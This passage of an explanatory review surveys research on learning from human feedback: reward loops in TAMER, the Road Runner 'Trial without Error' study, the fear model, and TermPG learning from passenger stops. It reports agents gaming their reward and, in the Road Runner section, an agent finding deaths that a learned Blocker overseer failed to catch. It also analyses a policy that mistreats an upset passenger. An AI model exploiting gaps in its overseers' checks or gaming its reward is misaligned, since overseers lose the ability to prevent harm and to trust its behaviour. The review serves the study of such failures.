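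The short-sighted robots had learned which moves were approved, which was no help once a wall blocked their route. Some of the far-sighted robots had learned where the water was. The test with unfamiliar cells is harder to interpret than the one with the wall, because different discount factors may have led robots to explore different amounts of the maze during training.

### What removing the ending costs

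The continuing version worked in a maze small enough for the program to re-plan from every cell dozens of times per move. In larger tasks, most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone built such a planner, aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible 40-step paths from the robot's position. With γ at 0.99, they compared three groups: full planning in the continuing maze (22 participants), local planning in the continuing maze (19) and local planning in the maze with an ending (18). This time training lasted up to ten successful runs or 450 steps.

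The local planner still performed poorly after the ending was removed. Significantly fewer robots completed all ten runs with it than with full planning (p = 0.0001). The median robot took 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 under full planning.

Knox and Stone suspect that praise caused this problem too. All values start at zero. Because trainers mostly give praise, cells near the robot soon gain positive values, while distant cells that the planner has never examined stay at zero. The robot therefore prefers familiar ground and never gets near the water, so its trainer has no chance to praise it there. Higher starting values would push the robot to explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things that its trainer had just punished.

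For local planners, overall success hardly differed between the mazes with and without an ending (all p > 0.49). Good behaviour may have lasted longer in the continuing maze, where 4 of the 11 robots that had managed a perfect run early on later went back to worse routes, compared with 7 of 9 in the maze with an ending (p = 0.09). Trainers may praise more freely after a perfect run, which would make the robot forfeit more reward by finishing the next one.

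The results in mountain car were more encouraging. With the same 19 frozen models, the continuing version beat the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per episode at 0.99, but performance fell steadily beyond 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The frozen models came from complete runs to the goal, so the learner started with some record of praise near it.

### Adding a way to fail

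When success is the only way out of a maze, trainers can crudely get a robot to succeed by punishing everything it does until it leaves. Knox and Stone prevented this by adding a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, both the pit and the water ended the run, so a robot that received only punishment would head for the pit. In the continuing version, both sent the robot back to the start.

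They tested each version with each planner, again at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 participants in each of the four groups. With full planning, robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the water ten times than those in the episodic version (p < 0.0001). With local planning, the difference was again not significant (p = 0.44).

In the episodic version, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits, and so reached the water by chance more often. Because the objective was wrong, better optimisation led to worse performance. A planner that looks safe in such a test may therefore become a problem when someone improves it.

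They recommended short-sighted learning for applications at the time and research into continuing, far-sighted learning. They also warned that different keys, instructions or tasks could change the results. Since they gave all participants the same two keys and much the same maze, the exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the effect.

### Do people mean their praise as reward?

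Psychologists Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found the same loops in a different task but drew a different conclusion. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, they asked people to teach virtual dogs to walk along a garden path into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a slider that ranged from a mild shock through scolding and praise to a few treats.

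Of 39 participants, 36 produced at least one positive circuit. This count didn't depend on numerical values for feedback, such as a treat being worth twice as much as praise, because participants had also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept. When Ho and colleagues did use numerical values, with a discount factor of 0.99, the count rose to 38. One six-step loop through the flowerbeds and back to the start earned an average of +1.20. In a second experiment, one group gave only physical feedback, from shocks to biscuits, and another gave only verbal feedback. Circuits appeared for 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

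Ho and colleagues argue that the trainers were using feedback to tell the dog which moves were right, not to give it a quantity to collect. A learner that interprets the feedback this way infers the intended route and has no reason to walk in circles. On this view, the designer makes the mistake by feeding the feedback into an algorithm built to accumulate it.

Their first experiments don't show how people respond when a dog starts circling, because each dog made only one move. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people also taught a learner over time, and the results again favoured the view that people use feedback to communicate. Some trainers in Knox and Stone's maze turned to punishment, which suggests that people do adjust when praise fails. Feedback also isn't always a judgement of whether a single move was correct. Among the dog trainers,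 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, while 15 marked each move as correct or incorrect.

The problem can also occur when people never press a reward key. Systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of clips usually assume that the person favours the clip with more reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider what happens if people instead prefer the clip with fewer mistakes. The system then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action, so no loop can have a positive sum.

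But learned approximations aren't exact. When clips have equal length, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences but can make the loops positive. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences, comparing an agent that took the highest-scoring action with one that accumulated the scores as reward. The two performed differently in 75 tests. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. The accumulating agent never ended the task when that loop was positive and always ended it when the loop was negative.

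They reduced the problem by including clips that run past the ending, where the agent sits in a final state with zero reward. This gives the scores a fixed reference point, but it also assumes that people place no value on the time after an ending. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) questions that assumption. If finishing frees the agent for other useful work, a person may prefer an early ending because of that work, which the zero reward leaves out.

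Knox and colleagues point out that the methods used to fine-tune ChatGPT and similar language models scored each reply on its own, in effect setting the discount factor γ to 0, even though a conversation has many turns. They call this choice unexplained, though it happens to make sense if the learned scores are advantages. TAMER also uses a γ of 0, which avoids positive circuits in both cases. A designer who wants the model to plan across a whole conversation has to raise γ, and then the sum of the scores around a loop matters again.

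## An Atari agent that lost lives on purpose under human oversight

In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent learned to die on purpose because dying raised its score. Its human overseers trained a classifier to block these deaths, but the agent found a way to die that the classifier missed. The opposite happened in Knox and Stone's maze, where praise taught robots to avoid ending the episode even though their trainers wanted them to end it.

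The experiment comes from *Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues. In the game, a coyote chases the player along a desert road. According to *OCAtari* (2023), the player starts with three lives and scores points by eating seeds or steel shot and by destroying the coyote. The player loses a life when the coyote catches it, a truck hits it or it falls off a cliff, among other mishaps.

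The game ends each life without a human decision. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers don't care if their Atari agents die millions of times, but they wanted a stand-in for real accidents, so they declared any death on Level 1 a catastrophe. They decided which deaths were unacceptable, and the game's score didn't reflect that decision.

### Blocking by hand, then by classifier

An ordinary agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, so a person had to intervene before a catastrophic action took effect.

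*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had already described the idea using a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person keeps it where it is and gives it a reward of -200 or lower. Once every dangerous move has come up, a table of blocked moves can replace the person. In that paper's tests, a program did the blocking. Saunders and colleagues used two of their own team as human overseers and worked in three stages.

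1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The researchers used the record of blocked and allowed actions to train an image classifier, called the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

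After a block in Road Runner, the agent received its penalty and had to choose again until the Blocker allowed an action.

The Blocker gives each action a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues proposed starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent could learn the game. They also picked catastrophes that could be prevented by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to play well.

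The scheme worked in two other games. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers. Both agents played well without causing any catastrophes.

### Why dying paid

If the Road Runner agent dies at the right moment near the end of Level 1, it repeats part of that level. An agent that has mastered Level 1 but not Level 2 earns more points by repeating that part than by moving on.

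In a constructed example, the repeated stretch lasts 100 steps and earns 10 points per step, while the agent can earn only 2 per step in Level 2. With γ at 0.99, the value Saunders and colleagues used, the repeat is worth 634 points and Level 2 is worth 200 even if it never ends, so dying is better even if the agent earns nothing after the repeat. A practised agent that could earn 15 points per step in Level 2 should move on, because Level 2 would then be worth 1,500 and dying at most 1,183. But an agent that keeps dying in Level 1 gets no practice in Level 2, so it never becomes good enough to make moving on worthwhile. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

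The trick works only while the agent has lives left. On the last one, dying ends the game and forfeits all further reward.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) calls such behaviour a score exploit, meaning that the agent maximises its score without achieving the game's stated objective. The paper lists Road Runner among eight Atari games where agents can find one through simple exploration. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically learn an exploit in Road Runner that looks very different from human play. The best human demonstration in that paper scored 20,200 points. A later agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) averaged about 448,000, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it mastered the later levels or kept repeating the first.

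Whether an agent gains by dying also depends on how the programmer records a lost life. Some researchers record it as a termination, so the algorithm assigns no value to the stretch of the game that the agent then repeats. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) defends this practice, arguing that it is hard to imagine a game in which the best policy would lose a life. Road Runner is close to being such a game, but dying there is best only for an agent that plays Level 2 badly. Saunders and colleagues list termination on a lost life as a setting for their Space Invaders agent but not for their Road Runner agent.

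Recording lost lives as terminations would remove the incentive to repeat Level 1, but it would also misrepresent the game to the agent, since play continues after a lost life. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps, one agent in the 2016 paper on score exploits averaged 1,127 points without this setting and 143 with it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends treating only the end of the whole game as a termination. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, does this by default. The agent can then learn what happens after it loses a life, including any advantage it gains from dying.

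### How the agent got past the Blocker

In the first full attempt in Road Runner, the Blocker prevented the usual exploit, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die and repeat Level 1, in a situation that looked different from the Blocker's training examples.

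The death rate had also spiked a few times before then, but reward fell during those spikes. The Blocker had missed some deaths that did not benefit the agent. Once the agent found the new exploit, dying increased its reward again, so training strengthened the behaviour.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker. The retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. The aim had been zero deaths, but at this rate the agent would still die 100 times in every million frames.

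A score exploit is a mismatch between the reward and the overseers' judgement. The Blocker added a second mismatch, between the overseers' judgement and its own predictions. When the Blocker failed to predict a death, the agent avoided both the block and the penalty and kept the points. The agent could exploit this without detecting the Blocker, because it tried many actions at random and training made the ones that earned more reward more frequent. It gradually came to favour the actions that the Blocker wrongly allowed.

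A test on stored examples can make a classifier look safer than it is, because those examples come from an early agent and the later agent visits different situations. Abel and colleagues had warned of this shift before the Road Runner experiment. It can affect any stand-in trained on human decisions, including the simulated passenger that Tennenholtz and colleagues trained on people's stops.

Simple judgements are easier to imitate reliably. In Pong, the forbidden zone always looks much the same, and the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone. Road Runner is harder because the agent can die in many ways.

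### A penalty that the agent forgot

A designer might try to do without the Blocker by making death very expensive. Saunders and colleagues tested this with agents that received the penalty but were free to carry out the catastrophic action. In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best return any agent had achieved without oversight, and in Pong it was 46 points larger. No later gain could therefore make a catastrophe worthwhile. (In Space Invaders, the algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or -1, so a penalty of that size was impossible.)

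The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. The agents protected by a Blocker seemed to learn faster and scored much better overall.

Saunders and colleagues investigated the cause in Pong. They counted how often the protected agent attempted a catastrophic action, since each attempt would have been a catastrophe without the Blocker. Such attempts could be accidents, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random, or they could result from continued learning that overwrites what the agent knew. The researchers switched off each factor in turn:

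| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Partly at random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning did. In an ordinary agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of one catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues concluded the agent was forgetting the penalty. They didn't repeat the test in Road Runner, so forgetting is only a plausible explanation there.

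*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the value of many different states, so an update for one state can change the estimates for others. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the training data, and nothing corrects the estimate when it drifts. Eventually the agent causes the catastrophe again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

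One demonstration of the problem used a player that earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. An agent quickly learned to stop short of the edge. With further training, it forgot about the edge and always walked uphill.

Correctly penalizing termination is therefore not enough, because the agent acts on its current estimate of the penalty, and that estimate can fade once the agent stops incurring the penalty.

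Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a few steps. The algorithm multiplies this probability by a constant and subtracts the result from its value target. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from permanent stores, so examples of danger remain available after the agent learns to avoid it. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Training an ordinary agent on its past catastrophes more often did not help.

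In their Atari experiments, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three games, but in Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent died about as often as before. They suggest the agent may have been accepting deaths in exchange for reward. Seaquest is also on the 2016 list of games with score exploits, though it's unclear from the list whether its exploit involves dying.

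The theory behind the fear model assumes that the best policy rarely comes near a catastrophe. If so, the model reduces the agent's reward only slightly. The assumption fails when dying increases reward, and the result then depends on whether the fear penalty outweighs the gain. The fear model is also a classifier that makes errors, so it protects against forgetting but doesn't remove the second mismatch.

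### Why a careful agent is expensive to supervise

Better training data might have closed some of the gaps in the Blocker, but collecting it takes human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate that time as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each of those examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

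The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, the overseer would have needed about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might play 100 million frames before it had seen every room with a ledge to fall from, and the estimated oversight time was a year or more.

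The penalties also affected which examples the overseer could collect. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After a few blocks, it stayed to the left of the first barrier, where it was safe from penalties, and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples under those two barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

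### Later work on learned overseers

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes an attempt to get better examples from the same amount of supervision. Its agent learned a model of its environment and used it to plan. A blocker trained on this agent's behaviour was on average 20% more accurate than one trained as in the Atari study. The test used a small grid world, so it doesn't show how the method would handle the variety of deaths in Road Runner.

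Researchers now use learned overseers with physical robots. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a model that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and corrects it, leaving people to handle the cases it can't resolve. The model is mainly meant to prevent wasted time, so a missed intervention usually matters less than a failure to prevent a catastrophe.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) limits the damage from a learned overseer's mistakes differently. Its system predicts when a robot's operator would take over and discourages the robot from actions that make this likely. It keeps the prediction out of the reward so that the operator's habits don't spread through the robot's value estimates.

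Exploits remain common. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including one that bypassed human oversight in a physical manipulation task. They argue that large pretrained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

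## A passenger who stops the car: learning unstated costs from terminations

The overseers in Road Runner could name what they wanted to prevent and label examples of it. A passenger who ends a drive only presses a button once, and may be reacting to several minutes of driving. Tennenholtz and colleagues asked whether an agent can infer from such stops what the passenger disliked, and use that to earn more reward.

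The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This assumption fails for a passenger whose annoyance builds up, because whether the passenger stops the car also depends on what happened earlier. The termination Markov decision process, or TerMDP, extends the model to include such a passenger.

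### How annoyance turns into a stop

In a TerMDP, every action in every state has a cost that the agent can't observe, and the costs add up over the drive. After each step, the passenger stops the car with probability

ρ(C - b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the total cost so far, including the cost of the latest action. The bias b sets how much patience the passenger starts with. The logistic function ρ turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. After a stop, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

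In a constructed example, the passenger has a bias of 4, and each coin the car picks up from the road has a cost of 1.

| Coins so far | Chance of a stop per step | Increase from one more coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The passenger decides again after every step, so these chances compound. A car that never touches a coin runs for about 56 steps on average before the passenger stops it, and a car with two coins runs for about 8.

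Because old costs stay in the total, the model can represent annoyance that builds up over nine lane changes. It also partly accounts for slow reactions, since a swerve still raises the chance of a stop a second later. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can offset earlier mistakes.

The model handles other reasons for a stop less well. It can account for a stop prompted by a call from the garage only through b. It also has to use the same b for a Sunday drive and a trip to the airport, and the formula has no term for inconsistent timing, which *GAINS* (2026), a method for robots, attributes partly to tired operators.

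### Working back from stops to costs

After every step the passenger either stops the car or lets it continue, and both choices are evidence of how much the passenger minds what the car is doing. If passengers let the car perform a manoeuvre a thousand times without stopping it, they probably don't mind it much.

Suppose a stop ended 18 of 1,000 recorded steps with no coins and 120 of 1,000 steps with two coins. Under the logistic model, C - b equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a stop. With no coins, C is zero and the log-odds are ln(18/982), or about -4, so b is about 4. With two coins, the log-odds are ln(120/880), or about -2, so C is about 2, or 1 per coin.

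Real drives mix many actions, so the algorithm has to estimate all the costs together. It scores each set of guessed costs by how probable they make the recorded drives, adding log(1 - ρ) for each step without a stop and log ρ for each stop. It then chooses the costs with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for large costs, which keeps a few stops from producing extreme estimates.

A signal after every step also makes it possible to separate the costs of actions that always occur in sequence. If a car swerves and then always tailgates, the stop rate after the swerve reflects only the swerve, while the stop rate one step later reflects both. The difference gives the cost of tailgating. A single signal at the end of each drive would give only the sum of the two costs.

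Estimation is hard where the curve is flat. In the example, the first coin adds only 29 stops per 1,000 steps. If b is 6 instead of 4, it adds about 4, and an agent needs very many steps to detect the effect. At the other end of the curve, an eighth coin raises the chance of a stop from 0.95 to 0.98, and few drives last long enough to provide examples of this.

Tennenholtz and colleagues measure this difficulty with a number κ (kappa), which is 1 divided by the slope of the curve at the flattest point a drive can reach, however rarely that happens. The slope at four coins is 0.25, which would give a κ of 4. κ rises to 57 if drives can range from no coins to eight, and to about 163,000 if a car can collect 16.

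### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem limits the error in the estimated cost of each action in each state. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, every such error is at most

constant × √(κSAHL³ / n) × a logarithmic factor

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum number of steps in an episode, L is a known limit on the overall size of the costs, and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that point of the episode. Quadrupling n halves the limit on the error, ignoring the logarithm. Earlier results for similar problems bounded the errors of all costs jointly, in a form that leads to an algorithm too slow to run.

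The second theorem concerns TermCRL (termination confidence reinforcement learning), an algorithm built on these estimates. Before each episode, TermCRL uses all the data recorded so far to estimate rewards, costs and the chances of moving between states. It then raises the estimated rewards and lowers the estimated costs, most of all for actions it has rarely tried. It computes the best policy under these optimistic estimates, runs it for one episode and adds the result to its data. The optimism leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions, so the passenger has to endure some unpleasant ones before the agent learns to avoid them.

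Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the current state and the accumulated cost are enough to choose the best action, without the full history of the drive. Rounding costs down to a grid keeps the number of possible totals finite, and a fine enough grid barely affects the result.

The theorem bounds TermCRL's regret, which is the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. With high probability, the regret is at most of the order of

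√(κS²A²H^8.5 L³K)

again apart from logarithms. It grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is too loose to predict how long learning takes in practice. With 100 steps per episode, the factor that depends on H is already about 316 million, although a drive can't earn more than 100. If every other factor were 1, the guaranteed average loss would fall below 100 only after ten trillion episodes.

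Both theorems also assume that people stop the agent exactly as the formula describes. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real preferences may not add up step by step.

### TermPG, the practical version

TermCRL keeps a count for every state and action, which is infeasible when the states are images. TermPG (termination policy gradient) replaces the counts with neural networks. It builds on a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy directly by making an action more probable when it led to a better return than expected. Training repeats five steps.

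1. The agent drives with its current policy.
2. The program cuts each drive into overlapping stretches, one ending at every step, and labels each stretch by whether the passenger stopped the car at its end. A drive that the passenger stops at step 200 yields one positive example and 199 negative ones. A stretch reaches back only a limited number of steps, called the window, on the assumption that passengers forget.
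3. Three cost networks learn to predict the labels. Each network assigns a cost to every step, adds up the costs in the stretch, subtracts a bias that it also learns, and puts the result through the logistic function. The networks train on different samples of drives, so they tend to disagree about unfamiliar driving.
4. For every step, the program takes the lowest of the three cost estimates. The agent receives their sum over the window as an extra input alongside the image.
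5. The policy gradient algorithm updates the policy, using the estimated chance of surviving each step as the discount factor.

The last step exploits the fact that a chance of being stopped works like a discount. The difference from an ordinary discount factor is that this one changes during the drive:

γ = 1 - ρ(C - b)

In the constructed example it is 0.982 with no coins and 0.5 with four. An ordinary agent learns about a small risk only from the few drives in which the passenger acts on it. TermPG puts the estimated risk into every value estimate, including those from drives that went well. (The programmer should then record the stop itself as a truncation, because a termination would charge the agent for the same risk twice.)

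In one line of the paper, Tennenholtz and colleagues incorrectly give this discount factor as ρ(-b), which is the probability of a stop when all costs are zero. It should be the probability of survival, 1 - ρ(-b). For a bias of 4, the printed formula gives 0.018 instead of 0.982. The formulas for TermPG are correct.

### Coins, small Atari games and five supervisors

Tennenholtz and colleagues built their five-lane driving game, Backseat Driver, for these tests. The car can move left, move right or stay in its lane, and it earns 0.1 for each on-screen vehicle behind it. A crash also ends the episode, with no penalty beyond the lost reward.

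In the first experiment, the simulated passenger disliked coins. The agent could see the coins, but its reward didn't include them, so it could learn about the dislike only from stops. Each coin added a cost of 1, the bias was 6, and the passenger forgot anything more than 30 decisions old. The chance of a stop was 0.25% per step with no coins in that window and 50% with six.

The second set of tests used four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games, each with an added hidden cost:

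- in Space Invaders, bullets that just miss the player's ship;
- in Seaquest, staying at medium depth;
- in Breakout, moving the paddle to either edge of the screen;
- in Asterix, standing next to an enemy.

Most of these habits are also risky for a player who only wants points. In Asterix, for example, an agent that avoids enemies to please its overseer also stays alive. The games therefore test costs missing from the reward more than costs that conflict with it.

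For the third experiment, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a driving agent without any stops and saved copies of it at different skill levels. These copies produced over 5,000 recorded drives. Five human supervisors watched a random selection and stopped a recording when the driving caused "continual discomfort", a deliberately vague instruction. They often reacted to a car that switched back and forth between lanes for no visible reason. Their 512 stops became training data for a model that then played the passenger in the game.

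The scores below are mean task rewards over five training runs. The stop penalty is a fixed deduction when the passenger stops the car, and the cost penalty is a deduction at every step proportional to the estimated accumulated cost. The scores exclude both deductions.

| Method | Coins | Human data | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
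| The same with memory | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Plain with stop penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| TermPG with stop penalty | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| TermPG with cost penalty | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Basic TermPG beat all three simpler methods in every column. The agent with memory could in principle have remembered everything it had done and inferred the passenger's mood, but it did worse than plain policy gradient in all but one test. It apparently needed some structure to connect its history to the stops, as well as the history itself.

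The size of the advantage is less certain. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that TermPG doubled the reward of the best simpler method in the coin test, but TermPG's 8.7 is only 47% more than the other method's 5.9. On the human data, basic TermPG scored 8.3 and the plain method with a stop penalty scored 7.4, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.7 over just five runs. A designer could have got most of the benefit on the human data by using a fixed stop penalty.

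The text and the table are also inconsistent about the cost penalty. According to the text, neither penalty greatly affected TermPG on the human data, but in the table the cost penalty raised the score from 8.3 to 11.8, a 42% increase and the best result in that column. In the coin test, the same penalty lowered the score by almost a third. No variant was best in every test, and Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend tuning the penalties for each task. Training also took 67% longer on average than with plain policy gradient.

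No human stopped the trained agents in person. The supervisors judged recordings of earlier agents, and a model of those judgements then triggered the terminations for TermPG. The experiment therefore shows that TermPG can adapt to a learned model of a passenger, but not that a human in the car would press the button less. The Road Runner agent showed that training can reward an agent for exploiting errors in a model that stands in for a human.

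### Which parts of TermPG matter

Tennenholtz and colleagues removed or altered parts of TermPG in turn:

| Version | Coins | Human data | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Average cost instead of lowest | 7.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Constant discount factor | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
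| Window half the true length | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Window twice the true length | 8.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The length of the window hardly mattered, which is reassuring because a designer can't know how long a passenger remembers. Overestimating it improved several scores. Optimism about costs helped a lot in Breakout and Space Invaders, but on the human data the agent did slightly better without it. Rewarding the agent directly for exploring uncertain costs mostly lowered the scores.

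Holding the discount factor constant hurt performance the most, but it also shortened the agents' planning horizon. The constant was 0.99, the value that the simpler methods also used, while TermPG's discount factor on a clean drive with a bias of 6 is about 0.9975. TermPG's agents therefore looked roughly four times as far ahead, and some of their advantage may come from longer planning rather than from any knowledge of the passenger. The paper doesn't include a run of plain policy gradient with a higher discount factor, which would help separate the two explanations.

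### Are avoiding stops and earning reward the same goal?

Tennenholtz and colleagues call the two goals aligned, which assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward after a stop is 0. If rewards were negative, the agent could use TermPG's cost estimates to provoke a stop, since it receives them as extra input and they would show how close the passenger was to pressing the button.

For an example with positive rewards, return to the passenger with a bias of 4, and suppose that a step in a clear lane earns 0.5 while a step that picks up a coin earns 1, because the coins lie in the fast lane. Costs never fade, there is always another coin within reach, and the drive continues until the passenger ends it. The future reward that the agent can expect is then:

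| Coins so far | If it avoids all further coins | If it takes the next coin and then does what pays best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

While the agent has taken three coins or fewer, the best policy is to avoid any more. Once it has taken four, the best policy is to take every coin in reach, because the passenger is by then so likely to end the drive that the agent has little left to lose. The agent wouldn't choose to get into this position, but it might end up there after taking a few coins it couldn't avoid. The best policy in a TerMDP can therefore treat a passenger worst when the passenger is most upset, which is the opposite of what most people would want from a driver.

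In the upper rows, the agent avoids causing discomfort only because a stop cuts off future reward. A cost penalty makes discomfort count even when it no longer affects the agent's future reward. In the coin test, the penalty lowered the task reward from 8.7 to 6. The ride could still have been better if the car also picked up fewer coins, but we can't tell because Tennenholtz and colleagues report only the task reward, not the number of coins or stops.

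The model assigns zero cost to discomfort that never leads to a stop. Tennenholtz and colleagues also warn that an agent may learn biased preferences, or that people may deliberately stop it to mislead it.

### People who change without leaving

A passenger losing patience may do something milder than end the drive, such as take the wheel for a minute or ignore the car's suggestions. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to cover such behavior. In the extended model, the person is always in one of several contexts, which might stand for moods or degrees of trust. The context affects the agent's reward and what happens next.

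As before, each step adds a hidden amount to a running total, and the totals determine how likely each context is. A new factor α, between 0 and 1, multiplies every past contribution once per step. With α at 0.99, a mistake loses half its influence after about 69 steps. The TerMDP is the special case with two contexts, "stopped" and "not stopped", and α equal to 1, so that nothing fades. Gradual fading is more plausible than TermPG's window, in which a passenger minds a swerve fully for 30 decisions and then forgets it.

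The practical algorithm, DCZero, adds estimates of these hidden contributions to MuZero, a method that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. In a test based on film ratings, DCZero recommended one of six films at each of 300 steps to a simulated user whose taste shifted with what they had already seen. It earned more reward than ordinary MuZero, with the clearest gains when the influence of past steps faded slowly. MuZero given the last 30 observations did better than DCZero only at α = 0.1, where little besides the latest step matters. The experiment supports DCZero's treatment of history but provides no new evidence about terminations, because the simulated users never left the service.

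### Explaining the agent to the person who stops it

So far, only the agent has adapted, which is wasteful if the passenger is mistaken. Tennenholtz and colleagues mention passengers who think safe driving is dangerous because an automated car can do things that a human driver can't. An agent that learns from these passengers stopping the car will drive more cautiously than it needs to.

Menkes and colleagues try to improve the person's judgement instead. Before supervising an agent that has finished learning, the person watches a few recorded episodes that should show where the agent drives well and where it doesn't.

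Picking the episodes is the hard part, since a random sample may show mostly empty road. Menkes and colleagues propose three ways to score a selection. Two measure how well a program can reconstruct the agent's value estimates from the selection. The third trains a simple classifier on the selected episodes and checks how well it predicts the agent's actions in other episodes. If a program can learn the agent's habits from these examples, perhaps a person can too. A search algorithm then combines good selections into better ones.

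A study with 160 people tested the third score using a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that only accelerated or only braked. Each participant watched five episodes, from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring selection, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. The analysis used only the five of the ten pairs that had a right answer. People who had watched the high-scoring selection chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

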